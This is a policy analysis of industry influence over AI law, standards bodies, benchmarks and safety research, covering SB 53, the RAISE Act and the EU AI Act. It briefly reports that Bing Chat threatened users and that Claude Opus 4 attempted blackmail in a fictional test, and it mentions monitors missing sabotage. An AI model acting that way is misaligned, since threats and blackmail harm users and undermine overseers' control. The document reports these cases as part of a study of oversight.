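SB 1047 was a much stronger bill than the law that replaced it. The best record of the changes is a September staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 1047 would have applied to models that used 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and prohibited them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have updated the definitions. If a model did serious damage, a first fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, which would be $50 million if that computing power cost $500 million.

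According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's objections led to changes that softened key parts of SB 1047 before the final vote. This is the most direct claim that one developer influenced the text of a state bill, but the changes never became law because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model. SB 53 addresses the second objection by replacing most of the strict standards with disclosure requirements. But it makes the first problem worse, because its main duties apply only to developers with both a very large model and very high revenue. Newsom's stated reasons therefore explain why the new law is lighter, but not why it covers fewer companies.

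Much of the narrowing happened in a few weeks in the summer of 2025. The same committee's July analysis describes an earlier draft and the committee's amendments to it, so the versions can be compared.

| | Drafts of summer 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at which the main duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries | Over 100 | Over 50 |
| Cyberattacks | The model carries out the attack or assists in it | The model acts without meaningful human oversight |
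| Theft of a model | Developers must report any unauthorized access | Developers must report it only if it leads to death or injury |
| Power to update the definition of a covered developer | Attorney general | Legislature |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |

Lowering the casualty threshold broadened the law, but most of the other changes narrowed it. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to help write software that shuts down hospital computers and causes $2 billion in damage. Under the July draft, the model's assistance was enough for the attack to count. Under the enacted law, the developer could argue that the attack doesn't count because the gang was overseeing the model. Or suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the model. The July draft would have required a report to the state, but the enacted law requires one only if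 someone is hurt. This gap is surprising because preventing such theft is a central aim of most developers' safety frameworks.

The committee wrote in its September analysis that these cuts were made "to address opposition concerns", and it listed most of them under that heading. This official account is unusually good evidence, and it is especially convincing on audits. The bill was meant to follow the advice of an expert group that Newsom had set up after his veto, and that group had emphasized independent evaluation, so expert advice can't explain why the audits were removed.

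The analysis does not identify which opponents asked for which cuts. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Meta, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported it, writing that it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed.

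Legislators supposedly raised the revenue threshold to satisfy opponents, but the last three groups objected in a joint letter to the bill's focus on large developers. They wanted it to cover any model with dangerous capabilities, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small developers can build one. Either a different opponent wanted the higher threshold, or the committee's explanation doesn't fit every item on its list.

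That letter is also relevant to the complaint that large companies use regulation to shut out smaller rivals, because in it the groups criticized an exemption for small companies. But they did so openly, and the expert group had also advised against thresholds based on a developer's size. The letter's other requests would all have made the law milder. The groups wanted 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, more flexible reporting deadlines, and no special protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. They got none of these, and the exemption stayed. The industry seems to have had considerable influence over the September draft but very little afterward.

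### From the RAISE Act as passed to the RAISE Act as amended

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, the bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

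Three industry groups with links to Meta, including the CCIA, opposed the bill, and some of them asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. She signed it in December, but only after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments repealed the original text and replaced most of it with text from California's law. They also removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fines by at least 90%.

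However, New York departed from the weaker law by keeping its own 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creating an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. The office can consider requiring more reports from developers, without going back to the legislature, if it thinks this would improve safety. California had removed a similar but narrower power from its attorney general.

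The evidence in the two states compares as follows.

| What one has to show | SB 53, summer 2025 | RAISE Act, after it passed |
|---|---|---|
| The companies had an interest in the outcome | Yes, since they would have to comply | Yes, since they would have to comply |
| They did something about it | Yes, through trade groups | Yes, through trade groups |
| The text moved the way they wanted | Mostly, though they disliked the exemption for smaller developers | Partly, since they wanted a veto and got a milder law |
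| It would have been different without them | Probably for some cuts, since the committee attributes them to opponents | Unknown, since the governor had her own objections and a finished California law to copy |

We can't attribute any of these changes to a particular frontier developer. New York's wording clearly came from California, but that doesn't show who persuaded the governor to use it.

Illinois adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk in 2026, so a few weeks of redrafting in Sacramento now determine which cyberattacks and thefts count in three states. The Illinois House passed its bill unanimously. The bill restored the audit requirement that California had dropped, which is easy to explain to voters, but kept the narrower definitions. Culpepper's theory would predict this pattern, though this is only one example.

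### What would settle who moved the text

The most useful evidence would be letters and suggested amendments that companies sent to legislators between July and September 2025. If a developer proposed the new wording on cyberattacks before it appeared in the bill, that would be strong evidence of the developer's influence. If the governor's staff asked for the wording first, the companies' role would be less clear. State Senator Scott Wiener had good reason to accept whatever Governor Newsom asked for, because Newsom had already vetoed one of his bills. In that case, researchers would need to know whom the governor's staff had met.

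A match between a law's wording and a company's letter can also be misleading. New York's bill already referred to a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in June 2025, so California's drafters may have taken their similar phrase from that bill rather than from a company. Tracing a definition therefore requires checking other bills as well as companies' letters. Interviewing the staff who made the changes might be quicker, but people on both sides have reasons to exaggerate or play down the industry's role.

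### Preemption and the federal bills

Congress could replace all of this through preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. States do the same to cities. SB 53 cancels local rules on catastrophic AI risk, and Illinois allows only the state to regulate frontier models.

In 2025, Google, Meta and OpenAI all argued for a single national framework, saying that conflicting state laws would slow the industry down. Anthropic lobbied against a proposal in President Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill" to block state AI regulation, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anthropic also prefers federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but in its letter on SB 53 it argued that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

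The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is only partly right. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes them as an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers them similar enough to form a national standard in practice. The three states' definitions are nearly identical, and a developer could largely satisfy all three laws by reporting within 72 hours and paying for the Illinois audit. This is a burden, but the requirements don't contradict each other. The complaint would be stronger if other states adopted different definitions.

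The states have also prepared for federal rules. California and New York may let developers follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of the state rule if it is at least as strict. Illinois has a similar clause, but it applies only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. These clauses give developers a reason to want strong federal rules, because a weak one would not excuse them from the state duties.

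By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the publication Transformer. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the bill that Hashim judged much stronger than the draft Anthropic circulated in October.
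- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers of advanced models get approval before each release.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended.

None of Congress's main proposals would override stronger state laws, which is the opposite of what Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted in 2025. But none has passed, and a company that loses on preemption can still try to change the definitions. The definitions would matter more in these proposals than they do in the state laws, because a developer just below the threshold would avoid having to ask permission under the MONITOR Act, while under SB 53 it avoids some paperwork.

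The California edits could also become part of federal law. In June 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to adopt the common core of the state laws. If Congress did so and that core included the definition of catastrophic risk, the narrower wording on cyberattacks would apply nationwide, even though no member of Congress had debated it in 2025.

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said there is no federal AI law because many in Washington are "captive to special interests" that profit from having no regulation, Capitol News Illinois reported. He may be right, but a motive alone doesn't show why no law has passed, and Congress also fails to pass many bills that no powerful industry opposes.

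### Why companies keep two documents

Developers can also limit a legal definition's effect on them by choosing which of their promises it covers. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their voluntary safety frameworks separate from their legal compliance documents, and the two kinds of document define the danger differently.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says in a footnote that it is using the term in its plain meaning, not as a legal definition, and that separate documents deal with laws such as SB 53. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, uses the figures from SB 53, which are more than 50 deaths or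 $1 billion in damage.

An accident that killed 60 people could therefore count as a catastrophe in the legal documents but fall below the level the voluntary ones mainly cover. Conversely, Anthropic's voluntary policy has a threshold for models that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress, but SB 53's definition covers rapid progress only if it leads to one of the listed harms.

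Companies have good reasons to keep their voluntary safety policies separate from the documents they write to comply with the law. Laws differ between places and change more slowly than a company's tests do. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework is partly meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and doesn't depend on legal thresholds of computing power. Anthropic wants to keep its voluntary policy focused on the risks it considers most important.

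Separating the legally required framework from the voluntary policy also protects the companies. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek a fine when a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as that document, and Anthropic has its Frontier Compliance Framework. The attorney general can take a company to court for breaking a promise in one of these documents, but the clause probably doesn't apply to promises that appear only in the voluntary policy.

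"Probably" is necessary because the law defines a frontier AI framework broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. An attorney general could argue that the voluntary policies also fit this description, regardless of their footnotes. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and that rule isn't limited to one document. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so it would apply more easily to a lie than to a sincere promise the company later dropped.

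Even the enforceable documents leave a lot to the company's judgment. OpenAI commits in its document not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it decides what is acceptable, using what it calls a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. It also describes many of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory. To win in court, the attorney general would have to show that OpenAI had departed from its own process, which is much harder than showing that a model was dangerous.

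When companies can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, each promise in a framework gives the state another possible reason to sue. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise keeping the framework modest and putting ambitious goals elsewhere. Legislators could make every published safety promise enforceable, but companies might then publish fewer of them. Legislators could instead write more of the requirements into the law, so that a company's duties depended less on what it chose to promise.

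## Who sets the standards and tests for safety?

Even a detailed law leaves many questions open. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy from AI systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, but does not specify how many errors are too many or how a company should count them. Whoever settles these questions partly decides what the law requires, and Culpepper's theory predicts that developers will strongly influence the answers.

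### From a broad duty to a concrete test

Technical standards set out how systems that the AI Act calls high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, can meet the law's requirements. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. A committee drafts each standard, outsiders comment on it, and national standards bodies vote. The Commission then reviews the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators treat it as complying with the matching part of the law. Companies may prove compliance another way, but according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, most firms would find it impractical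 to ignore the incentives to follow the standard.

The Commission announced the reference to the first harmonised AI Act standard on October 19, 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to control how it builds and monitors its systems.

Developers of frontier models have a separate route, the voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies and other groups, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board approved it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Code's Commitment 8 covers who inside the company is responsible for doing so. It divides the work into four jobs: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and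 providing assurance that the system works. The developer must describe in its safety framework how it has assigned these jobs. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns that requirement into a detailed checklist.

By this stage, part of a duty to protect society has become questions about how a company is organized. An inspector can answer them in an afternoon but will learn little about whether the model is dangerous.

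### Who writes Europe's standards

JTC 21 is the committee that drafts standards for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC set it up in June 2021, and by January 2025 it had more than 200 registered experts. Over 160 people attended its May 2025 meeting in Norway, in person or online, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation runs for the committee's task group on inclusiveness.

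Experts from companies write much of the text, but they do not vote on it as individuals. The 34 national standards bodies vote, and each takes a single position after consulting its own committees, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Development process in CEN-CENELEC Joint Technical Committees*. Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21's work but cannot vote.

Four organizations represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses. They can join any working group and submit a formal opinion on a draft, but the opinion doesn't affect the result of the ballot. In CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a set of slides for committee officers, ETUC, which represents workers, calls the right of opinion "nice to have" but says it has limited force. It describes the system as "pay to play", because companies can recover the cost of taking part through sales and trade unions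 can't. ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff to cover all standards, from face masks to wind turbines. It points out that influencing the vote would take an expert in each of the 34 national bodies. A multinational company with offices across Europe could come much closer to that.

The share of experts who work for industry is disputed. *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members and found that 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together making up 55%. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) said that almost a quarter of the corporate representatives were from US companies. The European Commission accepted at the time that industry was in the majority. But in February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates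 complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It based this on a questionnaire that the committee had sent to its own members.

The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' list had described themselves as independent, the industry share would be 38% instead of 55%. Outsiders can't check this because the committee's list of members shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

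The headcount may also matter less than who can keep attending meetings. ETUC reported in September 2025 that the draft standard on risk management had drawn more than 1,300 comments and the one on quality management more than 1,100. Working groups go through such comments one by one over months of meetings, which favors people whose employers pay them to attend. Small businesses have done better here than ETUC's complaint suggests, since their representative body, Small Business Standards, leads the working group responsible for both drafts.

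The work is also very late. The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025 and then by August 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft could skip the final vote if the national bodies approved it at the public comment stage. They also asked for small groups of "already active experts" to finish the six most delayed drafts. Comments on a draft that skipped the vote would have to wait for the next version of the standard. CEN and CENELEC (2025) called this exceptional and temporary, but ETUC reported that some of the committee's experts had concerns. The faster procedure gives more influence to the members of the small groups, and the most active experts are probably those who could best afford to take part.

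EU legislators have since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The delay helps companies that would have had to comply, but that doesn't show they caused it. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, attributes the delay to the difficulty of the subject, the search for consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard.

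### Industry forums and government testers

In the United States, developers deal more directly with each other and with the government. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on testing models and writing safety frameworks. Only the companies are members, and their representatives make up its board, so no regulator, union or consumer group has a vote.

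The Forum's guidance is voluntary, but SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. Although the law doesn't name the Forum, it is an obvious place to look for that consensus. Courts could therefore come to expect a practice that six companies agreed on among themselves.

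The federal government tests AI models under agreements with individual developers, with no committee involved. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed the first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each agreement gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after release. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the tests can stop cooperating.

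| Route | Who takes part | Who decides | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| European standards committee | More than 200 experts from industry and elsewhere | 34 national standards bodies, then the Commission | Companies that follow an approved standard are presumed to comply |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others | The Commission and the AI Board | Signing is an accepted way to show compliance |
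| Frontier Model Forum | Six companies by May 2024 | The member companies | None directly, though laws may refer to industry practice |
| US testing agreements | A federal office and one developer at a time | Both sides must agree | None, and the office cannot block a release |

Developers have the most formal control in the Forum, whose standards and tests have the least legal force. Standards and tests matter much more in Europe, where developers can write them but can't vote on them.

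### When a procedure counts as compliance

Companies can also shape a rule without sitting on any committee. The sociologist and legal scholar Lauren Edelman showed how in her work on American civil rights law, collected in her 2016 book *Working Law*. She called the process legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of a law comes partly from the organizations it regulates.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not clearly define it. Employers responded with visible measures such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to one another until they became standard. Judges first mentioned them in passing, then treated them as relevant, and finally accepted their existence as evidence that the employer had behaved fairly, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman and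 four colleagues studied 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and reported in 2011 that this deference had grown.

This can happen without anyone lobbying or intending to weaken the law, so most of it would not be capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. Some complaint procedures also surely helped some employees. Edelman's study measured how judges reasoned, not how much discrimination took place.

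Laws that require a developer to follow its own safety framework are an unusual test of Edelman's theory, because they start with the outcome it explains. American judges took decades to accept employers' procedures as compliance. California's legislators did much the same from the outset by making it an offense for a large developer to depart from a framework it had written itself.

Suppose a developer's framework promises two weeks of testing to see whether a model can help with cyberattacks. The company runs the tests for two weeks, finds nothing alarming and releases the model, which criminals then use to shut down a hospital. A judge in an ordinary negligence case could ask whether two weeks was enough. Under SB 53's rule about frameworks, the main question is whether the company did what it promised, and it did. A rival that promised six weeks and stopped after five would be in more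 trouble under that rule, although it tested for more than twice as long.

These laws have the result that Edelman warned about, but they don't confirm her explanation for it. Legislators chose this design openly, partly because nobody knew which tests to require. Better evidence will come when officials have to judge whether a framework was good enough. Her theory holds for AI too if they treat a well-organized document as proof of care even after a serious accident, but fails in this case if they ask what the tests could have detected.

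European regulators have more room to question companies, because the AI Act's own duty to reduce systemic risk still underlies the Code. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) appeared in October, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November. It matters a lot whether the Commission asked about the results of the companies' procedures or only whether the procedures exist.

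The Commission has already rejected one ready-made procedure, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization that many companies cite. It ruled that the standard was unsuitable for meeting the AI Act's quality management requirement because it addresses risks to the organization rather than the risks to people's health, safety and rights that the Act covers. This counts against a strong version of Edelman's theory, in which regulators drift into accepting whatever companies already do. National standards bodies nevertheless voted in 2025, by 21 to 0 with 5 abstentions, to proceed with adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. Companies will be able to advertise that they follow it, and customers may not know that it carries no presumption of conformity with the Act.

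In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) worry that developers' discretion and industry's role in writing standards could weaken the AI Act's limits on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. But they also find that the Act focuses relatively little on malicious misuse, while the Code requires extensive precautions against it, so filling in a law's details can evidently make it stricter as well as weaker.

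### How developers influence benchmarks

Much of the evidence about what a model can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Customers and investors use the scores to compare models, and researchers treat them as a target. Developers influence benchmarks by deciding which scores to publish and by training their models on similar tasks. Sometimes test questions end up in the training data, so a model can do well by remembering the answers.

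Chatbot Arena, a popular website, ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few companies could privately test many versions there and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

Choosing the best of many scores can make a model look better than it is. If all 27 versions are equally good and luck varies their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A rival with an equally good model and only one attempt would appear to be about 20 points behind.

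### A simulated market for AI tests

It is hard to find out how a whole industry responds to a change in testing, because no one can rerun the same year with different benchmarks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) instead uses a simulation that can be rerun. In it, six fictional AI companies compete over 40 rounds, with each round representing about a month. The simulation starts with four benchmarks modeled on real ones and adds nine more over time. It also includes 51 groups of customers, four kinds of funder, a regulator, a news outlet, and an evaluator that publishes the scores.

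Each company in the simulation has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. Each benchmark rewards a different mix of these abilities, and the companies have to guess the mix. They divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, see how their models score, and revise their guesses. Language models play the companies, the funders and the regulator in one version of the simulation, while in the other these actors follow fixed rules.

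Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a model's published benchmark score and how well the model met the needs of the customers for whom that benchmark was most relevant. Together, the 13 benchmarks gave more weight to reasoning and coding than customers did. They gave too little weight to communication early on, and too little to safety later, as organizations made up more of the customers. Even without cheating, companies that followed the scores therefore became strong in reasoning and coding and neglected things their customers needed more.

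Keeping the test questions secret is a common remedy, and Hassabis wants his proposed standards body to do it eventually. Dave and colleagues tried this with language models playing the companies. When they switched from public tests to private ones, the gap shrank on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. In all ten runs, it grew on the other three, which tested clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions.

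This happened because the simulated private tests measured a slightly different mixture of abilities from the public ones. In a simplified example with invented scores, a model gets 50 for medical knowledge and 80 for reasoning, and its customers' satisfaction is 58. The public clinical test is 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning, so the model scores 60.5, which is 2.5 points above customer satisfaction. The private test is half knowledge and half reasoning, so the same model scores 65 and the gap grows to 7, because the extra weight on reasoning raises the score without making customers any more satisfied.

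Private tests also did little to change what the companies built, at least in the version with fixed rules, where Dave and colleagues could separate changes in scoring from changes in the models. Scoring accounted for between 93% and 96% of the change in the gap. The scores usually became more accurate, but customers did not get noticeably better models.

The simulation is useful for generating hypotheses, but it is not evidence about how OpenAI, Google or any other real company behaves. Dave and colleagues write that it "predicts no real market". They chose by hand what each benchmark rewards and how the private tests differ from the public ones, and those choices largely determine which gaps grow. When they added a benchmark of specialist knowledge to the opening set, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never grew in the runs with fixed rules. The simulation also leaves out the internal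 tests for dangerous capabilities that safety frameworks depend on.

If models rank differently on the secret questions than on the published ones, a regulator could check why before relying on secret tests. Secrecy has made the test better only if the rankings differ because some companies' models had memorized the published answers, rather than because the two sets of questions measure different things.

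### The case for letting companies take part

The Commission defends industry's role partly by arguing that companies have the expertise and, as the main users of the standards, are likely to notice when a requirement is impossible to follow. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules on conflicts of interest like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that such rules would shut out every company that provides AI systems.

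But the Code of Practice suggests that companies can contribute their expertise without doing the drafting. The Commission also has some expertise. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their structure, scope and the level of detail in the technical requirements.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on November 25, 2026. She found no maladministration and concluded that the standards receive a meaningful review before the Commission approves them (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She also suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open.

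### What would show that companies weakened a standard

To show that company employees on the committee weakened a standard, one would need more than a count of them. One would need to find a strict requirement in an early draft, such as a rule that an outside laboratory must repeat a developer's tests, and a softer one in the published standard, such as a rule that the developer should consider "appropriate" review. One would also need evidence in the committee's records that developers asked for the change, and that neither the Commission's lawyers nor a national body wanted it anyway. It would also help to know whether some companies already met the strict requirement, since that would make it hard to believe the objection that nobody could.

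The best evidence would come from taking systems that pass the published standard and putting them through the test from the earlier draft. If many of them failed in ways that involved real dangers, the change made people less safe. If nearly all of them passed, the committee had probably just removed some unnecessary work.

Outsiders currently can't do most of this. CEN and CENELEC keep working drafts and minutes confidential, and they instruct participants in their code of conduct not to reveal a speaker's identity or employer. The Commission defends the secrecy partly on commercial grounds, since CEN and CENELEC own the copyright in the standards and earn money by selling them. If they published each comment on a draft with the commenter's employer, outsiders would have much of the missing information, and the standards bodies could still charge for the finished text.

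## Who produces the research that regulators rely on?

A legislature or standards committee can require a good safety test only if someone has worked out what a good test is. For frontier models, much of that research comes from the developers, who have the models, the money and most of the usage data. Culpepper's theory predicts that developers will have strong influence here.

### What developers choose to publish

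In February 2023, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. A report would have helped other researchers, but it would also have been bad publicity.

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI by five large developers and six American universities, dating from January 2020 to March 2025. They classed 1,178 of these as work on safety or reliability. The companies increasingly studied models before release and gave less attention to problems that appear once people use them. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance.

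Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives explain part of this gap, because a company has little reason to publicize findings that could hurt its sales. But the universities had no product to protect, and their figure was still only 6%. Lack of data better explains the universities' figure, since only the companies can see their users' conversations and internal incident reports.

Independent research on the most extreme risks is also scarce. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 AI safety papers at research venues from 2020 to 2025. Only 28, or 1.3%, dealt with controlling AI systems, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Neither count includes system cards, where developers report a new model's test results and where much of the work on these subjects appears. Regulators therefore have little peer-reviewed research to compare with the companies'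 own reports.

System cards still add a lot to public knowledge, and developers began publishing them before any law required it. Some of the results are unflattering, as when Anthropic reported in the 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 that the model often attempted blackmail in a fictional test scenario. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, so a voluntary norm has partly become law, as supporters of the race to the top would hope.

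Developers sometimes share safety research too. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests that each had run on the other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes talks about such an arrangement. A rival has the skill and motive to find flaws, but it may be lenient with a competitor that will test its models in return.

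### Funding and hiring academics

In 2024, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article urging policymakers to demand strong evidence before adopting strict rules. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 had business ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. The article now has a note saying that several authors have unlisted affiliations, but it doesn't name them. These ties don't show that the five were arguing for their companies, and 12 others signed the same text. But legislators would reasonably want to know about the ties before relying on the article.

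*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that industry is funding more AI papers, that these papers' citation impact is growing, and that they mostly cite other industry-funded work. The best recent figures on disclosure come from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that researchers with ten years of industry ties disclosed them in about 58% of their papers, compared with about 52% for those with a single year. The rates in AI research may differ.

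Funding can change what the researchers in a field collectively know, even if they are all honest. Suppose 50 researchers study how AI fails in hospitals and 50 study how to make it better at reasoning, and each writes one paper a year. If a company then funds 30 of the reasoning researchers so that each can write three papers a year, the field produces 110 papers on reasoning and 50 on hospitals. The share about hospitals falls from 50% to 31%.

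Other researchers also cite company papers much more often than university papers. Strauss and colleagues credited each institution only for its share of a paper's authors and found that the five companies averaged about 78 citations per paper on generative AI, compared with about 22 for the six universities. Some of this difference probably reflects quality, since the companies invented many of the methods that other researchers use.

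### Access to models and computing power

Universities can't easily build their own frontier models to study. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. In 2021, the US government gave $1.5 billion to non-defense academic research on AI, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

Outside researchers need a developer's permission to examine its unreleased AI models, so they depend on the companies they study. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this dependence with most other global scientific problems. A climate scientist, for instance, can measure the atmosphere without asking an oil company.

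In September 2026, Anthropic left the British government's AI Security Institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time, as Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). That same week, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had investigated cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, so it still accepted some outside review but chose who would do it.

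Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep its early access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Culpepper's theory suggests that developers would control such obscure arrangements, but here two governments also had a say.

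### Terms for outside testers

Amodei promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Yet both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

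The fear of revealing trade secrets is reasonable, but readers may need those secrets to judge a risk. If an evaluator finds that a company's monitoring software misses a certain kind of sabotage, a full explanation might reveal how the software works. If the company removes that explanation, readers will know that the weakness exists but not how serious it is.

The companies' position seems to have softened quickly. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it removes secret details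 but doesn't seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

There is no good count of how often developers cut important findings. The nearest measurement is the share of published safety papers that audit a system, which *Whose Safety?* put at only 0.4%, or about nine papers.

### The evidence in public comments

Even good research may not reach officials directly. According to *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026), only 4.7% of government policy documents in a large index cite any scholarly work, compared with 31% of think tank documents. The index isn't limited to AI, and officials may read more research on that subject. But the difference suggests that officials get much of their science from intermediaries, including the people who comment on proposed rules.

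Tran and colleagues examined the sources cited in public comments to US agencies about AI. They began with 13,698 comments on 40 dockets, the files in which agencies collect responses to a proposed rule or a request for information. They removed comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and near-identical comments from mass campaigns, leaving 2,664.

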